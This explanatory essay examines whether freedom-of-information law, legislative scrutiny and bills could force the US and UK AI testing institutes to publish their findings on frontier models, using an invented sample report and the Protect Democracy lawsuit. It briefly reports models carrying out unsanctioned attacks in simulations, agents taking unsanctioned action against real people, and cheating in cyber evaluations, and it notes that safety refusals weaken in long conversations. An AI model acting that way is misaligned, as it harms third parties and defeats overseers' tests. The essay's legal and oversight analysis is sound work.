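# Can the law make governments publish their findings on domestic AI models? Information requests, legislative scrutiny and bills in the US and UK

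## What the UK and US institutes test, and what they publish

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government scientists get access to a model, often before its release, and test whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a chemical or biological weapon. They also test how well its safeguards hold up against attempts to get round them. Developers take part voluntarily, and neither body works under a statute that requires it to publish its findings.

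A journalist, researcher or legislator who wants those results can file a freedom-of-information request, use the powers of Congress or Parliament, or try to change the law. Some of these routes could force a government to disclose its findings, while others would only allow it to.

### Two institutes created by executive decision

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the Biden administration set it up after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, but kept the institute. His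 administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

The US institute has since changed its name again. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers websites, reports, correspondence and other non-statutory documents across the executive branch. NIST's web page for the institute is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it gives no date for the change. The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the institute had used its old name "until recently", so the change most likely came in the six weeks after the order, and because of it. A presidential order could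 not have changed the name so easily if Congress had written the old one into law.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 its new director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, held the post for four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

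The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and that other parts of the department would handle bias and freedom of speech. He had also told the institute to test both open and closed models, wherever they came from, and had set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

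A minister made all of these changes on ministerial authority and told Parliament afterwards. Kyle promised in the letter to keep both Houses informed of the institute's work, but a successor could drop that promise without breaking any law.

### The testing agreements

Each institute gets access to models through voluntary testing agreements with developers, which also set out what stays confidential. The US institute signed its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These memoranda of understanding gave it access to major new models before and after public release. The institute was to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, and planned to work closely with its UK counterpart on that feedback.

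In May 2026 the US institute added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk reported at the time that the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament on 28 April, the minister (Narayan, 2026) put the UK total at over 30 models, from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The two totals are not directly comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations.

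The US agreements do not appear to help outsiders get test results. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency on testing. The US institute's published mandate does not include publishing results either. The six tasks NIST lists for it include making voluntary agreements, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and looking for backdoors in foreign systems.

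### What reaches the public

The UK institute, AISI, publishes a good deal, including separate entries from spring 2026 on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of its findings are unflattering to the developer. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It has also published an account of an incident in its own testing in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and a follow-up on why Claude Mythos 5 behaved as it did. A Trends Report from December 2025 draws on two years of evaluations, and a July 2026 study found cheating in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

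Even so, the list covers only part of the testing. The institute had tested over 30 models by April, but the list's titles and summaries up to the end of October 2026 name nine models from American developers, all made by Anthropic or OpenAI. They name no Google DeepMind model, although Narayan said the institute had tested the company's models. Of the three companies Narayan named, only Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

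The US institute used to publish in the same way. In November and December 2024 the two institutes issued joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, each done before the model's release. The US institute's later public reports on named models were mostly about Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek's. In June 2026 it was instructed to stop publishing.

The background to that instruction is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the order does not define.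 The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, on terms that include confidentiality and nondisclosure. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for sharing them with the public. It rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing. The order does not name the US institute, and the agencies need only consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST.

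A week later, on 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the US institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the details. The Journal's unnamed sources said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials behind the instruction. They linked the pause to concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected the institute to keep testing internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the president had given a new group work that the institute was already doing.

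There is little sign that the companies wanted this. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute the week before. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser about the reported halt. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help the whole research field, and pointed to the institute's public work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He asked them to let the institute publish "to the extent possible", which left the extent up to them.

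The halt has not stopped everything the US institute publishes. The institute has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. In July it joined the UK institute in a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST also continues to issue the institute's guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI systems add to what people can do. Either the instruction never covered foreign models or officials have made exceptions for them, but reports on American models have stopped appearing. The administration gave the agencies until 1 August to design the new framework, and the pause has continued for four months past that date.

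On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in an article ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the White House had recently asked officials at the institute to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The Associated Press wrote that the institute had no permanent leader, had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's, and had stopped publishing its research. That last claim is too broad, because the institute has published guidance and assessments of Chinese models, but it fits the reports on American models. Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the institute more money and attention. The White House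 did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions.

### Four kinds of record

Someone who asks for "the government's records on AI testing" could mean any of four things, and getting one may reveal nothing about the others.

A developer and an institute sign a testing agreement before the testing starts, so it contains no results. It would show who may see what, and perhaps whether the company can object to publication.

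The review framework is the July 2026 US document on voluntary government review of advanced models, drawn up under Executive Order 14409. The administration has refused to release it, and a lawsuit is now challenging that refusal. Because the framework too is about procedure, a win for the plaintiffs would not by itself make any test scores public.

Developer material is whatever the company supplies, such as descriptions of how a safeguard works, internal test results and comments on an institute's draft. Companies have a commercial interest in keeping much of this private, and the institutes have a reason to respect that interest, since a developer that feels exposed can stop cooperating.

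An institute's findings, meaning its own conclusions from testing a model, are the records that matter most here and the hardest to separate from the rest. For example, testers may conclude that a filter fails on a certain type of question, and know how the filter works only because the company explained it. The conclusion belongs to the government, but a paragraph setting it out may reveal something the company told the institute in confidence. Much of the argument over disclosure is about whether officials can separate the conclusion from the confidential information, and whether the law requires them to try.

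### Four legal positions

Whether findings come out depends on what the law asks of the officials who hold them.

| Legal position | What sets it in motion | If officials would rather keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Power to publish | An official's own choice | Nothing comes out |
| Duty to publish | A date or event fixed in law | They break the law |
| Duty to report to the legislature | A date or event fixed in law | They break the law, but a report they do send may stay private |
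| Right to request | A request from outside | They must release the record or rely on an exemption |

Both institutes now work from the first position, so the UK institute's long list of publications and the US institute's silence on American models have the same legal footing. They differ because the people in charge have made different choices. This discretion is also why the June instruction could take effect without any change in the law.

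A duty to publish removes that choice if it is tightly drafted. A phrase such as "as appropriate", which Trump used in Executive Order 14409 for sharing assessments with researchers, leaves officials almost as much discretion as a power to publish would. The order also states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so an outsider could not sue to enforce even a firm instruction to publish in an order with that clause. Some of the bills now before Congress to establish the US institute in statute deal with publication, and how much disclosure they would secure depends on similar details of wording.

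Under a duty to report to the legislature, the government must give information to elected members, who may or may not be free to pass it on. Kyle's promise to update both Houses loosely resembles such a duty, but it has no deadline, no required content and no consequence if no update follows.

The right to request is the only one of the four that an ordinary member of the public can use alone, and freedom-of-information laws in both countries grant it. An official who receives a request has to look for the record and release it unless an exemption in the law allows or requires the public body to withhold it. The right covers only existing records, so a requester cannot use it to make an institute test a model or write up a test that it left as raw data.

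### An invented sample report

Few real reports on American models are public, so we will use an invented report about a fictional model and company to show what each legal rule would release or withhold.

1. **Model name and dates.** The model is Example-1, made by Company A. The institute had access from 2 March, finished testing on 20 March and sent the company its draft a week later. The company released the model on 6 April.
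2. **Test methods.** The testers set the model 50 hacking tasks and gave it ten attempts at taking over a simulated company network. Chemists then tried to talk it into giving instructions for weapons.
3. **Scores.** The model solved 31 of the 50 tasks and took over the network in three of the ten attempts.
4. **A safeguard weakness, in general terms.** The model's refusals on chemical weapons become less reliable in long conversations. The report leaves out the prompts that worked.
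5. **Developer-supplied technical details and comments.** Company A explains how its filter decides what to block. It also objects that the testers spent far more on computing than an ordinary user would.

Parts 2, 3 and 4 are the institute's own work, and part 5 is the company's. Part 1 is harmless after 6 April, but in March Company A's competitors could have learned from the name alone that a new model was on its way. The US institute has tested models that were still unreleased when it announced its total. Part 4 is the most awkward of the five, because customers deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know about the weakness, but so would someone hoping to exploit it, even without the prompts.

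## Requesting test findings under the US Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which took effect in 1967, gives anyone the right to ask a federal agency for a record and to sue if the agency refuses. In court, the agency has to prove that one of the act's exemptions applies. If the requester wins, the court orders the agency to release the record, even if NIST or the White House objects. For the US institute's test findings, the result is likely to depend on whether they were "obtained from a person", as the exemption for business secrets requires.

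### From the request to the courtroom

A request goes to the agency that holds the records. For the institute, that is NIST, whose FOIA office is in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked that office for the institute's communications with members of its consortium of outside organisations. In *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, the journalist Feathers (2024) asked the same office for the consortium's minutes, and NIST sent some documents. Minutes of meetings with outsiders are much easier to release than model test results, so this shows little more than that the office answers requests.

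Other agencies may hold copies of the findings. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may join the tests and give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. A requester can write to those agencies too, though the same exemptions apply to every copy.

A request has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), by the US nonprofit Protect Democracy, is a useful example. The group put the complete text of the unpublished review framework first on a short numbered list of records. It told staff to search emails, text messages and messaging apps, and asked for the records of how they had searched. It also asked for a fee waiver, which the act allows when release would add significantly to public understanding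 of government and would not mainly serve the requester's commercial interests.

An agency has 20 working days to respond. A requester can ask for priority by showing a "compelling need". A newspaper or campaign group must show that its main activity is informing the public and that the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. The Commerce Department has ten calendar days to decide whether to speed up a request to NIST. Agencies can easily miss these deadlines. Protect Democracy had received no records when it went to court on 1 September, about three weeks after making its request.

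A 1987 executive order also requires agencies to notify a business before releasing material the business may regard as confidential, so that it can object. The agency then decides whether to release the material. When a passenger group asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for records on the Boeing 737 MAX, FAA staff accepted most of Boeing's objections but disputed some. Boeing withdrew the disputed objections, and the FAA released the material they covered. A company that fails to persuade the agency can sue to block the release, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA case.

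A requester who gets a refusal has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, which then has 20 working days to decide. After that, the requester can sue. If the agency missed its deadline for answering the original request, the requester can sue without appealing first. The requester may file in Washington, D.C., in the district where the records are, or in their home district. The choice can matter because judges in different parts of the country read the exemptions differently.

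In court, the agency normally has to produce a *Vaughn* index, named after a 1973 case. The index describes each record or passage the agency is withholding and gives the reason. Without one, the requester has to argue about documents that only the agency has seen. Protect Democracy asked for an index along with the records, but agencies rarely supply one before a lawsuit.

Even when an exemption covers part of a record, the agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Courts presume that agencies have done this properly. *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023), the 737 MAX case, required a requester to bring some evidence that the agency had held back too much. The passenger group had only asserted this, while the FAA had sworn statements that narrower redactions would leave single sentences and fragments with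 no meaning. The ruling came from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so it binds the trial judges there.

### What makes business information confidential

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets. It also covers privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person. A company counts as a person here, but a federal agency does not.

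The trade-secret part is narrow. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the act, the D.C. Circuit limits it to secret, commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes and devices used in making a product. In 2001 that court held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets, because they concerned the finished product and not how the manufacturer made it. A score on a hacking test also describes performance. Company A's explanation of how its filter works, in part 5 of the sample report, is much more likely to be a trade secret.

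Most disputes are about the wider category. "Commercial" has a broad meaning, but its limits could matter for a bad test result. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit ruled that information must be commercial in itself, and that the commercial consequences of releasing it are not enough. A trial judge in Washington had already rejected damage to a company's reputation as a reason for withholding information. Company A therefore has a weak case if its only complaint is that customers would think less of Example-1.

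The Supreme Court changed the meaning of "confidential" in 2019. For decades, agencies had often needed to show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm in order to withhold its information. Then the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops took in food stamps. In the resulting case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (Gorsuch, 2019), the Court dropped the harm test and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

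The ruling had a limited effect on AI developers, at least in Washington, because the D.C. Circuit had already dropped the harm test in 1992 for information that companies hand over voluntarily. Developers take part in the institute's testing voluntarily.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether an assurance of privacy is always necessary. Trial judges in Washington have treated the lack of one as a factor to weigh, and have accepted implied assurances. But an agency that told companies it would publish their information cannot easily call it confidential later. The unpublished testing agreements are therefore important evidence, since a clause promising secrecy would help the government and one reserving the institute's right to publish would help the requester.

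A general promise of openness does not count as an explicit statement that an agency will release documents. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA's administrator had promised transparency, and Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen". Judge Tatel ruled that neither promise was an explicit statement that the FAA would release the documents.

Competitive harm can still matter under a separate test. Since 2016 an agency may withhold a record under an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. Courts disagree about how this applies to Exemption 4. Trial judges in Washington and the federal appeals court in New York require harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A trial judge in northern California held that the loss of privacy is itself the harm, which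 would mean that information covered by the exemption almost always passes the test. NIST would therefore have to explain in Washington or New York how publishing "31 of 50" would damage Company A's business.

### Did the government obtain the scores from anyone?

None of this matters if the information came from the government itself. In the closest precedent, from 1969, NIST did the testing.

The Veterans Administration (VA) bought hearing aids for veterans, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) tested samples sent in by manufacturers. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, asked for the results. In *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (Croake, 1969), a trial judge in New York rejected the VA's claim to Exemption 4. The VA had obtained only the hearing aids from outside the government, and government staff had produced the data with their own expertise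 and equipment. The fact that the samples were free made no difference, since the public had paid for the testing.

A model that a developer lends to the institute looks a lot like a hearing aid that a manufacturer sends to the VA. The comparison is weaker if the model runs on the developer's computers, because the government then supplies only the questions and the staff. Even then, the developer has not given the institute a score.

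In an older guidance note, *Protecting Intrinsic Commercial Value*, the Justice Department tells agencies that Exemption 4 cannot cover information generated inside an agency, even if it is extremely valuable and cost a great deal to produce. In 1999 a trial judge in Washington used much the same reasoning to rule that the health department could not withhold one of its audits under Exemption 4, because the audit did more than summarize or rework what outsiders had supplied.

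The hearing-aid ruling is of limited use to requesters. It does not bind other courts, and the appeal ended in 1971 without a decision on the merits because the case had become moot. Croake also ordered the release of only the raw scores. He let the VA withhold its overall quality scores, which he thought might mislead buyers, and its scoring formula, because manufacturers might design hearing aids to do well on it. No FOIA exemption covered either, so he relied on a judge's general power to weigh fairness. Appeals courts later split over whether judges have that power in FOIA cases, and the D.C. Circuit was among those that said they do not. AI testers similarly worry that developers will train models to pass a published test, but under the D.C. Circuit's rule that worry would not by itself justify withholding the test.

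A company would probably cite a 2004 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Government inspectors at a raisin company's plant had recorded observations based on the raisins' weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture. The court held that this was information obtained from a person. I find that hard to reconcile with the hearing-aid ruling, since in both cases government staff measured a company's product.

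A requester could avoid the raisin precedent by suing in Washington, D.C. But a developer headquartered in California could bring a reverse-FOIA case in that state, where the precedent binds trial judges.

Other rulings that favour companies have a more obvious basis, because the agency was reworking numbers that someone else had supplied. Courts have applied Exemption 4 to a ratio that an agency calculated from employers' figures, and to an agency's analysis of data from mining companies. The institute's score for Example-1, by contrast, comes from running the model. If the institute's report averaged that score with Company A's own test results, the combined number would be easier to withhold.

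The most important recent ruling came in the 737 MAX case. After two crashes killed 346 people, a passenger group requested the documents behind the FAA's decision to let the aircraft fly again. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. Four contained the FAA's comments on Boeing's submissions. Judge Tatel accepted that the FAA had written the comments, but ruled that Exemption 4 still protects a company's information when it appears in an agency's document.

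The passenger group had asked the court to limit that protection to text that repeats or summarises what a company supplied, excluding an agency's analysis. Tatel refused because the statute makes no such distinction. The test in Washington is now whether releasing the text would reveal the company's confidential information, and the agency has to explain why it would. Tatel added that agencies can often release at least part of such comments, and the FAA had released two of the four documents in redacted form.

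A competitor who reads the score of 31 out of 50 learns how good Example-1 is at certain hacking tasks, but nothing about how Company A trained it. The government's best argument for withholding the score is that an unreleased model's ability is a private fact about the company's product, which the company disclosed by giving the institute access. That argument has some force in March, but much less after the release on 6 April, because customers can then run their own tests.

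The case for withholding scores would keep some force if the institute had tested a version that was never released to the public. NIST wrote in May 2026 that developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Outsiders could not reproduce those scores, and the company could argue that they are information about a private product. Even then, a score reveals less than a design would. The requester has the stronger argument for disclosing scores on a released model and, by a smaller margin, scores on the special versions. The rulings on hearing aids, raisins and aircraft do not settle the question for AI.

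What NIST must release about the safeguard weakness in part 4 depends on how the finding is worded. A tester can observe from outside that "refusals become less reliable in long conversations". If the finding also said that the filter reads only the last ten messages, and the institute knew this from Company A, NIST could black out that explanation but would have to release the observation.

In August 2024 NIST declined to share the testing agreements it had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). NIST was responding to a reporter, and it would have to meet a stricter legal standard to withhold the agreements under FOIA.

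In 2016 a New York judge held that the terms of immigration-detention contracts were not "obtained from" the contractors, because the government had negotiated and agreed to them. Other judges have examined more closely where a term came from. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Smolen v. FAA* (2023), a dispute over draft labour agreements, the court asked who had first supplied the information, regardless of who wrote the document. A clause on who may publish test results looks like a jointly negotiated term, while a list of the developer's upcoming models would be the developer's information.

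### When officials must withhold

Most FOIA exemptions allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act can remove that choice by making it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and certain other business information without legal authority. Penalties include up to a year in prison and loss of the job. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the act covered everything in Exemption 4, so an agency that could withhold business information under the exemption generally had to. *Argus Leader* widened Exemption 4, and the Department of Justice notes that the act and the exemption may no longer cover the same information.

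The act does not help an agency withhold information outside Exemption 4, because FOIA then authorizes officials to release it. Croake also thought the act did not cover the hearing-aid scores at all, because anyone with the right equipment could have produced them. In practice, though, an official who releases too much in a doubtful case risks prosecution, while withholding too much leads at worst to a lawsuit against the agency.

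Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects. As the *Statutory Appendix* to a Supreme Court filing sets out, that statute must either leave officials no discretion over withholding or specify particular criteria or types of material for withholding. If Congress passed it after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, it must also expressly cite Exemption 3. The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363, one of the bills to put the institute into law, would need that citation to protect records under Exemption 3.

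An existing statute, section 3710a of title 15, could block the release of the institute's findings. It governs cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. It forbids the release of confidential business information that the partner supplied. The laboratory's director may also protect results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. A very similar clause in the U.S. Code (2010), covering another research programme, allows officials to exempt such results from FOIA.

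Under a CRADA, it might not matter that government scientists produced the score, because the law would let NIST treat it as though Company A had supplied it. NIST would still have to show that the score would count as confidential if it had come from the company, which is harder if the company publishes similar scores for its models. Since the protection is optional, a requester could also ask for the record of the director's decision to apply it.

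It is not publicly known whether the testing agreements are CRADAs. NIST described the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding. Its May 2026 announcement uses only the word "agreements", including for the two it had renegotiated. By contrast, NIST used the term CRADA for an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit software developer, in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

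This suggests that the developer agreements are not CRADAs, but it is far from proof. Section 3710a defines a CRADA by what the two sides contribute to the research, so an agreement with another title could still be one. NIST could also have changed the legal basis when it renegotiated the agreements. Their text would probably show whether they are CRADAs.

### Drafts, opinions and classified tests

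Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. It mainly protects deliberation, meaning the advice and argument that come before a decision, and generally doesn't cover facts. Croake ordered the release of the hearing-aid scores partly because they were objective measurements, and he thought even the scoring formula was too mechanical to count as advice. By the same reasoning, "31 of 50" is a fact, while a scientist's note urging the institute to warn the public about Example-1 is deliberation.

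The June 2026 halt on public reports makes this exemption a greater obstacle to requests. If officials stopped a report before anyone approved it, NIST could call it a draft. In a 2021 case brought by the Sierra Club, the Supreme Court ruled that a draft does not become final just because the agency never writes another version. The scores in an abandoned draft should still count as facts that can be separated from the deliberation and released, but NIST could argue that choosing which results to include was part of the deliberation.

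The institute may weaken its claim that drafts are internal documents by showing them to developers. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that letters between the Interior Department and Native American tribes were not internal documents, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. Company A also has its own interest in what the report says about Example-1. A requester could argue that the draft stopped being internal when the institute sent it to the company, and that the company's comments were never internal.

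Exemption 5 also gives some protection to commercial information that the government generates itself. The Supreme Court recognised this in 1979 for information the government produces while preparing to award a contract. The protection is meant to prevent the government from being disadvantaged in its own dealings, so it is poorly suited to a voluntary safety test, in which the government is not choosing a supplier.

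Exemption 1 is simpler and harder to challenge. It covers information that officials have properly classified, under criteria in an executive order, to protect national defence or foreign policy. The agency has to explain the danger of disclosure, but judges usually defer to it. NIST lists "unclassified evaluations" among the institute's tasks, so Exemption 1 should not cover the institute's ordinary reports. Officials could still classify a particular result, however, and the May 2026 agreements support testing in classified environments.

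The classified testing process under Executive Order 14409 adds to the risk that findings will be withheld. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the method for deciding which models it covers, not the review framework. Even if a court agrees, scores from the classified process could remain secret, and the government could withhold more findings by moving more of its testing into that process.

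### What a request for the sample report would produce

The table assumes that the request is for a finished, unclassified report and is made after Example-1 has gone on sale. "CRADA" means the exemption is available only if the testing agreement is a CRADA.

| Part of the report | Exemption 1: classified | Exemption 3: another statute | Exemption 4: confidential business information | Exemption 5: internal deliberation | Likely result |
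|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model name and dates | Unlikely | Weak, even with a CRADA | Weak after the model's release | Does not cover plain facts | Release |
| 2. Test methods | Possible for the chemistry tests | CRADA | Weak, as the institute designed them | Weak | Release of most of it |
| 3. Scores | Possible if they show a dangerous ability | CRADA, for up to five years | Disputed, but the requester has the better case | Weak | Release, perhaps only after a lawsuit |
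| 4. Safeguard weakness | More likely than for the other parts | CRADA, for up to five years | Depends on whether the wording reveals the filter's design | Covers advice, not the observation | Uncertain |
| 5. Developer's details and comments | Unlikely | CRADA | Strong | Weak, as an outsider wrote them | Withheld |

Timing matters most for part 1. In 2015 a trial judge in Washington let the government withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme because publicity might affect their business. The D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling that information must be commercial in itself makes that argument harder to win, but NIST would still have a good case for withholding the name before 6 April.

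Only classification would change the table more than a CRADA. A CRADA could let NIST keep both the scores and the weakness secret for years after customers start using the model, whereas without one NIST has to argue that its own measurements reveal something that belongs to Company A. It makes little difference to part 5, because Exemption 4 is strong enough alone. FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress, which has other ways to get even that material.

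### How to word the request

A requester might ask for "all records about the testing of Example-1". That would cover years of emails, raw logs and everything Company A had sent. NIST would have to review it all and consult the company about much of it. The passenger group in the 737 MAX case had a similar problem. It wanted the basis for the FAA's decision, and most of that was in Boeing's documents. A Boeing paralegal stated under oath that even the tables of contents would show competitors how the company worked.

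A better request for the sample report would be:

> I request the latest version of the institute's evaluation report on Example-1, whether or not it is marked as a draft, excluding passages that reproduce or describe information supplied by Company A.

This gives up part 5, which the requester would almost certainly lose anyway, and focuses the argument on the institute's own work. The words "latest version" matter because, after the June halt, NIST could truthfully answer a request for the final report by saying that there is none.

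Someone who wants only the result could ask for records "sufficient to show" how many tasks the model attempted and how many it solved. NIST might then release one page of a spreadsheet. FOIA applies only to existing records, so the request should also ask for the task-by-task results in case NIST never totaled them.

A request should also cover records created during the months it waits to be processed. Feathers did this by asking for minutes up to the date on which NIST processed the request. The request should give all three names the institute has had since 2023, because a search for only the newest could miss most of its files. It should also include the model's public name and any known earlier name.

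It would also make sense to first send a separate, shorter request for the title page of the testing agreement and its clauses on legal authority, confidentiality and publication. These few pages contain no test results and should not take long to review. The requester would then know whether NIST can rely on section 3710a, and what it promised the developer about secrecy, before spending money on a lawsuit over the scores.

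## The lawsuit over the unpublished US framework for reviewing models

Protect Democracy sued within a month of requesting the review framework. The case is *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, number 26-3064 in the federal trial court in Washington. By the end of October, the government had released 132 heavily redacted pages and withheld another 60 in full, including the framework.

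### The decision to keep the framework private

The White House decided against publication before anyone filed a request. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nothing in Executive Order 14409 required agencies to publish the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official added that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

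The next day, officials went through the document with invited companies. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Officials did not let companies scan or photograph the final text, so they are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

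The public knows about the framework's contents only from people who were briefed on it. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download. The review would last up to 30 days and involve officials from several parts of the administration. During that time, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly. One of Axios' sources said the government was in effect telling developers that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

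The White House did not explain the secrecy at the time and did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons. Officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later in August. Some people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right called on the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

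### Requests to four agencies

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent almost identical requests to four agencies. Two are White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). ONCD's head, Sean Cairncross, is one of the officials who reportedly told the US institute to stop publishing. The other two are the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

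BIS had shown in June how much power the government could use over a model. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), it used export controls in a way no one had tried before, and Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. Before BIS lifted the controls on 30 June, the government let Mythos 5 return only to certain "trusted partners", and it did not publish who they were or how it had chosen them.

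The request had six parts, which El-Mallawany (2026) set out in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, a sworn statement by the group's lead lawyer on the case. Three concerned the framework:

- its complete text;
- records identifying the companies that were taking part, or that officials had invited or considered;
- records identifying the legal authority for it.

The rest asked for the terms of participation in GOLD EAGLE, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. The White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities, on 14 July.

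Protect Democracy asked each agency for priority treatment. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge the request. OSTP replied that it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked for the text in the body of an email. Protect Democracy resent the request on 25 August, which restarted OSTP's deadlines. ONCD said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy treated that as a refusal of priority treatment and appealed the next day, but had received no answer by 1 September.

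ONCD did have a large backlog. The Office of the National Cyber Director (2026) reported 144 overdue requests for the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). But it received only 13 new requests that quarter and processed 110, so it was clearing old requests much faster than new ones arrived.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, 25 days after making the request. The ordinary limit of 20 working days ran until 4 September at the earliest. The group could sue sooner over the agencies' failure to grant priority, because that decision had a shorter deadline. Its claim that the agencies had failed to produce records was a few days early, but this matters little now that the government has answered.

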